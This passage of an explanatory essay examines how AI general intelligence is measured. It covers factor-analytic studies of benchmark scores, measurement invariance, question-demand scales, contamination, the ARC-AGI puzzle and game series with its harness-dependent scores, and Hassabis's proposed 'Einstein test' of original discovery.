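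Later studies have mostly found one dominant factor too. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports a single factor that leaves some patterns unexplained. For instance, models that did better than expected on a common-sense test tended to do worse than expected on a factual accuracy test. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds one factor behind the scores of 156 models, and argues that this exposes a weakness of current benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks.

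| Study | Test-takers | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical studies of people | People | Varied | One general factor explains 40–50% of the variation |
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues | 29 models | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | One general factor explains 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 10 | One general factor explains 75% |
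| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | One general factor explains 90% |

### What the factor might be

These numbers make AI look more general than people, but two measures can correlate strongly without a single ability producing both. Among all the pupils in a school, from age 5 to 18, vocabulary and shoe size would correlate strongly because older pupils know more words and have bigger feet.

Newer models also tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time, the general factor's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, so release dates explain only part of the pattern. Other possible causes include overlapping training data and developers' habit of optimising for well-known benchmarks.

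Kearns argues that the general factor in such studies is largely a proxy for model size, measured by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. He built an alternative statistical model in which size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, and his model predicted scores on benchmarks he had left out more accurately than an existing method based on size and performance trends. But size probably isn't the whole explanation, because in Ilić and Gignac's sample the number of parameters correlates with the general factor at 0.54, which accounts for only about 29% of the differences between models on that factor.

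Krakauer thinks the general factor is weakening as developers build models that specialise in reasoning. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among eight models released in the year after March 2023, but only 64% among four models released since September 2024. He acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a trend.

He also points out that once he removes the general factor, most of the remaining correlations between the five benchmarks are negative, averaging −0.24. He takes this as a sign of hidden specialisation, but removing the factor almost guarantees negative correlations. All five benchmarks contribute about equally to the factor, so each model's five leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, and a high score on one must be offset by low scores on others. With five equally variable benchmarks, the average correlation would be −0.25 whatever the models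 were like.

Even a strong general factor would not justify testing AI the way employers test applicants. The factor describes only differences between models, so it can't reveal a weakness that all of them share. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' exam. If every model scores zero on a test, those scores can't correlate with scores on other tests. A person who excels at calculus, essay writing and logic can almost certainly remember yesterday's meeting, but a model's results in those subjects are no evidence that it can.

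### When the same score means different things

Comparing people with machines also requires measurement invariance. A test has this property if test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

A test might rank people accurately and rank AI models accurately without supporting any comparison between the two. A bathroom scale that added five kilograms for men but not for women would have the same problem. It would rank the men correctly among themselves, and the women too, but it could show a man as heavier than a woman who in fact weighed more than he did.

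Digit span, the number of digits someone can repeat after hearing them once, does not measure the same ability in a language model as in a person. People's limit of about seven comes from having to hold the digits in mind while new ones arrive. A language model has the whole list in its context window and can access it while answering, so repeating 50 digits, which would be an extraordinary feat of memory for a person, is more like copying from a page.

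A test score also has different implications for a machine's other abilities than for a person's. People with better working memory tend to reason better, but GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text on Hendrycks and colleagues' exam and zero out of ten for reasoning.

Tests can also be unfair to machines. GPT-4 received full marks for writing but none for working with letters, which includes tasks such as filling in the gap in "do_r". That combination of scores would be very puzzling in a person. But software divides a model's text into chunks called tokens, which are often whole words, so the model doesn't process individual letters the way readers do. Burnell and colleagues describe this process as a flawed form of perception and cite trouble with spelling as a symptom. A spelling test therefore partly measures how a developer split up the text.

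Psychometricians check whether a question measures the same ability in two groups by comparing test-takers who do equally well on the rest of the test. Suppose one question in a memory test asks for an eight-digit list to be repeated, and a group of people and a group of models each average 70% on the other questions. If half of the people and all of the models can repeat the list, the digit question isn't measuring the same thing in both groups. This method only works if most of the other questions are fair. If every question favours machines, comparing the questions with each other won't reveal it.

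### Rating what each question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start with the test questions to try to avoid depending on any group of test-takers. They object that factor analysis gives different results whenever researchers add new models, and point to the change from three factors to one within months.

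The researchers wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands, and how much. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. They left out working memory and processing speed because they don't find those ideas very informative about AI.

Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. In one famous question, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves it to a box. Working out where Sally will look for it might rate a 4 for understanding other minds, but it rates 0 for quantitative reasoning because it needs no mathematics.

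Rating questions by hand is slow, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of five people (average correlation 0.86). A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success, provided that no other demand on the question is higher. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science.

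This resembles item response theory, except that the written scale sets a question's difficulty in advance, whereas in item response theory a question is hard if many test-takers fail it. Llama answered 62% of the science questions correctly. If the test had included many more level-5 questions, that percentage could have fallen below 40%, but Llama's ability would still have been 4.3.

The ratings also show what existing benchmarks measure. Zhou and colleagues found that the Chinese-style civil service exam questions in one benchmark, which supposedly test logical reasoning, also make considerable demands on most of the other abilities. An exam that requires extensive knowledge, for example, is not a pure test of logic. Several tests of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they could barely distinguish a good system from a very good one.

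To test whether the scales can predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model for each of 15 AI systems. Each model's only inputs were a question's 18 ratings and how hard the answer would be to guess. They measured how often the model gave a higher chance of success to a question the system got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time.

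| Questions to predict | Correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 84% |
| Questions from new tasks | 81% |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 75% |

A language model trained to make the same predictions did as well as the simple model on familiar tasks, but its accuracy fell to 79% on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. It took 300 hours to train for each system, compared with four seconds for the simple model.

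These results are the best evidence so far that a profile of a machine's abilities can help predict its performance on tasks outside the test, though 75% is far from certainty. They don't prove that the scales measure what their names suggest. Questions that demand a lot of abstraction usually demand a lot of logic too, so either ability could explain a correct answer. Only about 300 questions contributed to the scores for understanding other minds. The best system in the study, OpenAI's o1, answered 84% of the questions correctly, so testing newer models would require harder ones.

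*Scales++* (2025) also uses 16 of the scales to choose small sets of questions that are cheaper to run than whole benchmarks. But neither project gives the questions to a large sample of people, so researchers can't yet convert an ability score of 4.3 into a human percentile.

### Tools that stand in for abilities

Even a well-designed test leaves open what counts as part of the test-taker. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of "capability contortions", in which an AI system uses a strength to compensate for a serious weakness. A developer might put a company's entire email archive into a long context window to make up for a model's lack of long-term memory, or connect a model to a search engine because it can't reliably recall facts from its training.

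The case against giving credit for such workarounds is that they stop working as tasks get longer. Suppose a context window holds 750,000 words and a project generates 50,000 words of emails, documents and meeting transcripts a day. The window fills up after 15 working days. The system then has to leave something out, while a human colleague who has forgotten most of the wording still remembers why the team rejected the first design. Long contexts also take a lot of computing power to process and can make it harder for a model to find what matters. Search can retrieve a document, but it is no substitute for learning from experience. Anyone who mistakes these workarounds for real breadth may expect AGI too soon.

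Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They argue that a score for the bare model would become less and less informative because customers don't use the bare model. The human brain also consists of interacting parts, and intelligence tests measure how people perform with all of them working together. The researchers think the division between short-term and long-term memory in human brains may not apply to machines, so they would measure how much information a system retains, for how long and how accurately, however it stores that information.

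The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because a good enough test would expose most harmful contortions without banning them. To find out whether a system can remember a month of work, testers can give it a month of work. A system whose context window overflows will fail, but one that keeps excellent notes may pass. Passing with notes supports the claim that the system can manage a long project, but not the claim that the underlying model learns from experience. Testers can run the system with and without notes and label each result.

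### Whether only performance matters

This suggests a more general objection to worrying about construct validity, which is that if a system gives the right answers, it doesn't matter how it got them. A customer who receives a good translation doesn't need to know whether the translator has humanlike language abilities. Morris and colleagues' definition of AGI rests on the same view.

The objection that only performance matters is correct for any task that testers can check directly. But a claim that a system has general intelligence is mostly about tasks nobody has checked, and how the system gets its answers affects whether it will succeed on those. Two students may both score 90 on an algebra exam, one by understanding algebra and the other by memorising last year's paper. Their scores will differ once the questions change. Machines don't have to solve problems the way people do, as long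 as their method also works on problems outside the test.

Contamination is the simplest way for a score to become misleading. A model that can solve 60% of problems of a certain kind would average 60 correct answers on a 100-problem test, but 72 if it had already memorised 30 of the answers.

Faulty questions usually lower scores. If a test has the wrong answer recorded for ten of its 100 questions, a system that solves every problem will score only 90. A score of 98 would be suspicious, because the system would have to match at least eight of the wrong answers, most likely after seeing them in training. Such flaws also make small differences between the best systems hard to interpret.

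The format of a question also affects the score. Someone who knows the answers to 60% of four-option questions and guesses the rest will score 70% on average. Combining ten simple sums into one question lowers the score instead, because a single mistake loses the whole mark and makes a system look much worse at arithmetic than it is.

Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, greatly altered models' scores. He also cites evidence that companies distorted Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, by reporting their results selectively.

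### Checks that would help

Rewording questions, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, is the easiest check for memorised answers. If a system scores 90 on the original questions and 70 on reworded ones, it may have relied on memorised text. But the new wording might also be harder to understand, so testers should give both versions to people who have seen neither. If their scores also fall by 20 points, the wording explains the system's drop.

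Keeping the questions private gives stronger protection, but testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's computers. It helps if the developer agrees not to keep the questions for training, and replacing them regularly also helps.

Testers should also measure each ability in several formats. If two tests both measure reasoning, models' scores on them should correlate more strongly than scores on a reasoning test and a reading test. Ilić and Gignac's data don't show this pattern. They classified both HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, and a set of elementary mathematics questions as tests of reasoning, but the two correlated at only 0.45. HellaSwag correlated at 0.95 with WinoGrande, a reading test. In both HellaSwag and WinoGrande, models complete a text by choosing from a list, so the format may have affected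 the scores more than the ability did.

The most demanding check is to predict how test-takers will perform outside the test, before collecting the results. Suppose an AI system and a group of people all score at the 60th percentile for memory and planning. Testers could give them the same week-long job, such as organising a conference, with the same tools and information. If the tests measure the same abilities in both, the system should do about as well as the people. If it instead forgets the speakers' dietary requirements within days and double-books the main hall, its score does not indicate the same abilities as a person's.

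## Tests of learning in unfamiliar tasks: the ARC-AGI series

Another way to keep memorised answers out of a test is to set problems of a kind the system has never met and see how quickly it learns to solve them. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, designed such a test in 2019, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded, now runs three versions of it, ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3. By November 2026 the best AI systems scored above 95% on the first two. On the third they scored about 80% or 100%, depending on the software around the model.

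### Why skill is a poor measure of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that developers can produce skill in a system either by writing their own knowledge into it or by giving it so much practice that it rarely meets anything new. In the extreme case, a machine could play a board game perfectly by looking up the best move for every position in a table. Changing one rule would make the machine useless, whereas a good human player would adapt within minutes. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes Chollet's remark that intelligence is a process and skill is its output.

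His definition of intelligence, efficiency in acquiring new skills, therefore takes account of what a system knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the tasks went beyond that practice. In simplified symbols:

Intelligence = the average, over the range of tasks, of V × D / (P + E)

V is the value of the skill the system reaches on a task. D is the difficulty of generalising, which is high if practice reveals little of what the final test requires. P is the system's prior knowledge and E is its experience, counting only what is relevant to the task. Knowing French adds nothing to P when the task is chess. The full formula also averages over the courses of practice a system might get.

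Suppose two systems reach the same skill in a new game, with V = 1 and D = 0.6, and both start with P = 0.1. One needs experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The other needs 2.9 and scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 2.9) = 0.2, so by this measure it is a tenth as intelligent on that task.

These numbers are invented. Nobody can calculate the real ones, because Chollet measures D, P and E by the lengths of the shortest possible programs. This makes his formula as impractical as Legg and Hutter's, so he uses puzzles as a substitute. If a puzzle is unlike anything the solvers have practised, E should be small for all of them. If it requires only Core Knowledge, psychologists' term for the basic understanding of objects, space and simple physics that people have from early childhood, P should be about the same for all of them too. Differences in score should then mostly reflect the ability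 to learn.

*On a measure of intelligence* is favorable to the definition but questions whether efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence. An elderly physicist may pick up a new card game more slowly than a bright ten-year-old, yet few people would call her less intelligent overall. Hendrycks and colleagues would score her knowledge and her on-the-spot reasoning separately, while Chollet designed his puzzles to test only the reasoning.

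### A grid puzzle from start to solution

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair made up of an input and an output. The solver has to work out the one rule that turns every input into its output, then apply it to a new input. In the small invented example below, R, B and G are red, blue and grey squares, and dashes are empty squares.

| Example 1, input | Example 1, output | Example 2, input | Example 2, output | New input |
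|---|---|---|---|---|
| – R – – | – – – – | – – – – | – – – – | R – – – |
| – – – – | – – – – | – – B – | – – – – | – – – B |
| – – – – | – – – – | – – – – | – – B – | R – – – |
| – – – – | – R – – | – – G – | – – G – | – – – – |

At least three rules fit Example 1. The grid might turn upside down, every coloured square might move down three rows, or each square might fall until something stops it. Example 2 rules out the first two. Turning the grid upside down would put the grey square at the top, and moving the blue square down three rows would push it off the grid. Under the third rule, the blue square lands on the grey one, as it does in the output.

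In the new input, the lower red square therefore falls to the bottom row, and the upper one lands on top of it. The blue square falls to the bottom of its column. The bottom two rows of the answer are "R – – –" and "R – – B", and the rest of the grid is empty. A solver gets credit only if every cell in the grid is right.

Real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 squares in ten colours, and usually two to six examples, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). The rule changes from one puzzle to the next, so a solver can't reuse the last answer.

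### The rise of scores on the first two versions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical paper by the foundation, reports that scores rose slowly at first. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models were improving rapidly at other tasks, but making them larger barely raised their scores on these puzzles. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5% through test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights using the few examples in the puzzle before the model answers. That December, OpenAI's o3, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%.

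ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning. A solver might have to apply several rules in order, or work out that a small symbol in one corner determines the colour of shapes elsewhere. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure people could solve every one. An average puzzle took them about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1.

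In May 2025 the best AI model solved 3.0% of the tasks in ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition reached 24.03%. By December, according to ARC Prize, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6%, and a system that repeatedly revised its own answers had scored 54%. ARC Prize's list of results shows GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. By then, both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 were close to saturation.

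These results show that AI systems can now infer an unfamiliar rule from a handful of examples, which language models could not do in 2023. But the systems may have needed a lot of experience to do so, because developers can train them on puzzles in the same format. A model can write new grid puzzles, solve them, have a program check the answers and then train on the successful reasoning, and it can repeat this millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened with the leading models, intentionally or not. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt didn't mention ARC or explain which number stood for which colour, but the model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colour code ARC puzzles use.

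Very narrow systems can also do well. Cognizant trained a small model only on ARC data, and it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after roughly four hours on a single chip, but scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report that a program with no neural network scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 each. Neither system can hold a conversation or write an email, so Chollet's warning that developers can buy skill also applies to his own puzzles.

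### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, cd82, one key turns a container and another pours paint. The player has to discover both, then realise that the goal is to copy the small picture shown in the top left corner.

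The foundation wanted to test four abilities: exploring, building a model of how the game works, choosing a goal, and planning how to reach it. The earlier puzzles had mainly tested model-building, because they supplied all the information at the start and the goal was always to produce a finished grid.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has already learned. The designers used no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, so a player can't rely on knowing that a key opens a door. They had a program make up to a million random moves to make sure that luck could not solve any level after the first. To check that two games were different enough, they wrote a program to solve each one and tried to write a single program for both. If one program of 200 lines or fewer could replace two 200-line programs, the games were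 probably too similar.

There are 135 games. The foundation published 25 and keeps the rest private, using 55 for its own tests of commercial models and 55 for competitions, according to *Schema* (2026).

To get a human baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles. According to ARC Prize, it paid them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they finished, and they attempted about nine games per session. Each of the 135 games was solved by some of its players, but this doesn't show that a typical person could solve them all.

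The score depends on how many actions a system takes, compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a, its score for that level is:

Score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1

If people need 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio penalises systems that try every action until one works. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that, at launch, h was the second-best result among ten first-time players. The foundation now uses the median among players who completed the level. This standard is easier to meet, but it still overstates human performance because it excludes players who gave up.

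Later levels count for more. If the levels of a six-level game are weighted from 1 to 6, the weights add up to 21. A system that solved the first level of every game but no later ones, and took three times as many actions as people, would then score (1/9) × (1/21), or about 0.5%.

The scoring system counts only actions, not time, computing power or money. Thinking doesn't affect the score, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, so a system can consider a thousand possible moves and be scored only on the one it makes. This favours machines that can do a lot of thinking before they act. Comparing machines and people by cost would give a very different result. In one set of official runs, GPT-6 Astra cost $26,098, or about $475 per game, whereas the human players cost about $13. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) similarly found that systems with about the same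 accuracy on ARC puzzles could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

### What the early models lacked

At the launch in March 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest of any AI model, at 0.37%. GPT-5.4 scored 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%, as The Decoder reported.

The foundation then studied 160 runs by two slightly newer models, GPT-5.5 (0.43%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.18%). According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the most common problem was that the models identified what individual actions did but couldn't combine these facts into an understanding of the game. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the container by its fourth step and the key that poured paint by its sixth. It never inferred that it had to line up the container before using the paint to copy the picture.

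The models also misidentified new games as familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated one game as if it were like Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, but the game was about combinations of keys. Other runs went wrong because a model treated the game as Tetris, Pong or Frogger. Wide knowledge was a handicap here, because a slight resemblance to a familiar game was enough to make a model pursue the wrong goal.

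*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* gives a different explanation, that perception matters more than planning. People see a coloured picture, while a language model typically receives a list of 4,096 numbers, one for each square. If the paper is right, models score low partly because it is hard to find objects in a list of numbers. Burnell and colleagues would classify that difficulty as a failure of perception, not learning.

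Scores rose quickly that summer, from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July to 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 began translating the games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do before. This looks like the ability Opus 4.7 lacked, since an equation connects separate observations into a rule.

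Part of the gain may have come from practice. Opus 5 was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the format became public, so the company could have trained it on similar games, though there is no proof that it did. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, his private set of puzzle games, and found a much smaller improvement over the previous model, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on a particular genre of game, though a few games from one tester can't establish how much of the new skill, if any, came from such training.

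### One model with scores of 62.7% and 99.9%

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the private games with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% on the same games with its Provider Adapter harness. The harnesses differ mainly in what information the model keeps between moves.

With the Standard harness, the model loses its reasoning after each request and keeps only the notes it wrote for itself. With the Provider Adapter, the model keeps its earlier reasoning, which outsiders can't read. When the record gets too long, the provider's software condenses it, a process called compaction.

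OpenAI had asked for something like this in July. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company described a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under official conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and use compaction. Overall it scored 38.3% in OpenAI's own tests, compared with 7.8% in the official ones, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported. (These two scores differ by a factor of almost five, while OpenAI's title claims a tripling, so they may not come from the same set of games.)

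Chollet accepted much of the complaint. He objects to harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided testers report them along with the cost. An experiment with Duke University supports this distinction. With a hand-designed harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the high score largely reflected the designers' intelligence.

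The table compares scores under the two conditions. The Standard scores of the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). ARC Prize's results page doesn't specify the harness for the higher Fable 5.2 score, which presumably came from an adapter.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
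| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Many reports in September compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which exaggerates the improvement because the two models used different harnesses. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this. The fair comparison is on the Standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large gain in two months.

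Memory also mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning effort set to "none". The Standard test therefore depends heavily on how well a model writes notes to itself, and even a model that understands a game perfectly may fail if its notes omit an important fact.

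ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it treats all providers alike and because a future AGI should be able to cope with it. Equal treatment of providers is a good reason to use the harness for ranking models, but the second reason is weaker for comparing models with people, because no person played under those conditions. The human players remembered why they had made their last move, and they might have done much worse if a different person had taken over after each turn. The adapter comes closer to treating models and people alike, although the players had neither a written record nor software to condense it.

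Under those conditions, Astra at its maximum reasoning effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It took notes on each game in a compact shorthand, recording the position of each object and the order of the planned moves. The foundation had expected people to need fewer actions than machines even after machines could win the games, and it acknowledges that this was wrong for the best models.

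### Whether AGI arrives when the easy tasks run out

After o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, Chollet wrote that we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

The criterion doesn't require anyone to list mental faculties or choose a rule for combining their scores. It is also hard to game, because a developer can't train for a task that nobody has thought of yet. Morris and colleagues similarly invite critics to look for tasks that people can typically do but a system can't.

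However, passing a test can never show that the criterion has been met, because there may be another task that people find easy and every AI system fails. One such task is enough to show that a gap remains. The best available evidence is how hard people have to look for one. About five years passed before any system did well on ARC-AGI-1. Systems took 16 months to pass 90% on ARC-AGI-2 and just over five months on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter. This suggests that such tasks are getting harder to find or that AI is learning to do them faster. It may also reflect how much more effort companies now put into a famous test.

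The scores also can't measure how wide the gap is. Suppose people find 1,000 tasks easy and an AI system can do 990 of them. A test built from only the other ten would give that system a score of zero. The foundation deliberately looks for such tasks, so a score below 1% at launch shows that the designers found a real weakness, but not that AI fails at most things people find easy.

The foundation says that each version of the test samples a different part of one fixed goal, which it now describes as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is its answer to anyone who feels that replacing the test every time AI passes it changes the standard for AGI. The foundation also said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so this reservation predates Astra's success. Semafor's headline at the time, *AI research foundation releases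 test that will warn when AGI arrives*, went further than the public claim the article reported from Chollet, which was that rapid gains would be real progress towards AGI.

I find this defence mostly sound for the definition but incomplete for the tests.

A definition can stay the same while designers increasingly choose tests that current systems do badly on. The 2019 puzzles, for example, did not require a system to choose a goal without instructions. Designers could guard against this by announcing, before the next launch, how many new tests in a row a system would have to pass on first exposure before they accepted that no tasks remained that were easy for people but hard for AI.

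### What the puzzles leave out

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize agrees that the result is a major milestone but doesn't call the system AGI, because the games are a small and tidy part of what people deal with. In the games, unlike in a nurse's work on a busy ward, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, every level has a definite solution, and nothing changes while the player is thinking.

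The games also leave out language, other people and anything that takes longer than an afternoon. Most take a person only a few minutes, so they don't test whether a system would remember next week what it learned today. Most people can easily remember a colleague's name for two days, but GPT-5 got no points for that kind of memory on Hendrycks and colleagues' exam. If the 2026 models still can't do this without notes, they fail Chollet's criterion on a task outside his own tests.

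*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the broader objection that a test tied closely to one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. The three versions answer this only in part. Moving from grids to games widened the range of tasks, and systems that had done well on the grids did very badly on the games at first. But that drop also shows that a high score on one kind of unfamiliar task guarantees little about performance on another.

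Systems that anyone can run on modest hardware are still behind. Entries in the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition had to work offline. Faisal reports that the winner scored 72.56% and that no one won the $700,000 grand prize. On ARC-AGI-2, the best entry scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier.

According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and wants it to test whether AI can create new ideas instead of applying known ones. This could move the series away from Chollet's criterion, because inventing something is not easy for most people. A failure would still show that AI lacks an ordinary human ability if the tasks require only small inventions, such as finding a new use for a broken umbrella, but not if they require ideas that few people ever have.

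## Tests of original discovery: could an AI have found relativity?

Demis Hassabis wants to test AI for ideas that few people ever have. In February 2026, during an AI summit in India, he proposed training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily quotes him as saying that a system that managed it "would be AGI". No system has passed this "Einstein test", and the models trained only on old text are so weak that their failures reveal little about the leading systems of 2026.

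### The proposal and its variants

Hassabis has described several versions of the test. Huxiu's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) discusses one in which a system with a 1901 cutoff must come up with special relativity, the theory of space and time that Einstein published in 1905. Mentat's *The Einstein test* gives the cutoff as 1905 and quotes Hassabis as saying that current systems "clearly can't" do it. He has also asked whether a system could invent a game as good as Go, instead of just playing Go at champion level.

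All the versions of the test follow from the word "all" in Hassabis's definition of AGI, since human minds came up with both relativity and Go. According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he also means the test to cover long-term planning and understanding of the physical world. Einstein worked on general relativity, on and off, for eight years. In heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis says today's AI has a "goldfish brain". A system that forgot its reasoning after every session could hardly sustain a project like Einstein's.

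### Deriving the consequences and finding the premises

In Newton's physics, speeds add up. Someone who walks forward at 5 km/h on a train going 100 km/h moves at 105 km/h relative to the ground. But the 19th-century equations for electricity and magnetism give light one fixed speed, and in 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to find the variation in light's speed that physicists expected from the Earth's motion. Huxiu recounts that most physicists looked for an explanation within the old framework, while Einstein gave up the assumption that time passes at the same rate for everyone. He started from the premises that the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity.

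The rest takes surprisingly little mathematics. Imagine a clock that ticks whenever a flash of light crosses the distance L between two mirrors. At rest, each tick takes L/c, where c is the speed of light. If the clock moves sideways at speed v, the light has to travel along a diagonal, so by Pythagoras' theorem (ct)² = L² + (vt)², and each tick takes:

t = (L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²)

At 60% of the speed of light, the square root is 0.8, so each tick takes 1.25 times as long. Moving clocks therefore run slow. A school pupil can follow this derivation, but choosing its premises, as Einstein did, was harder.

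In *LLMs can’t jump*, Google DeepMind researcher Zahavy (2026) makes the same distinction for general relativity. He thinks a language model could plausibly derive the theory's consequences if given Einstein's assumptions, but could not find the assumptions itself. Deriving consequences is deduction, generalising from many examples is induction, and coming up with an explanation for something puzzling is abduction. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease, but doubts that they can invent a cause nobody has yet put into words.

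Zahavy chose general relativity because Einstein had little data. The one known anomaly was a drift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) per century, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. Zahavy argues that a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would also have added a planet. He attributes Einstein's insight to physical imagination. Einstein pictured a person in free fall, who would feel no weight, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable without an outside reference.

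This explains why data alone were not enough, but it doesn't show that a language model could never make the leap. Published theories also gave Einstein a reason to doubt Newton. Newton's gravity acts instantly over any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light, so at least one of the theories had to change. A system can detect a contradiction like this without new measurements. Huxiu grants that AI could do so, but expects it to look for a repair within the old framework, which is what most physicists did.

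### How to run the test

The first step is to choose the training data, and its cutoff date matters a great deal. Einstein first published the link between gravity and acceleration in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to estimate how far the Sun bends starlight. Training data that included everything published through 1911 would therefore already contain the leap that Zahavy considers so difficult. The system would still have to describe gravity as the curvature of space and time and find the right equations, which took Einstein another four years. Hendrik Lorentz published the central equations of special relativity in 1904, though he interpreted them differently, so a system with a 1905 cutoff would have less of that theory left to discover than one with a 1901 cutoff.

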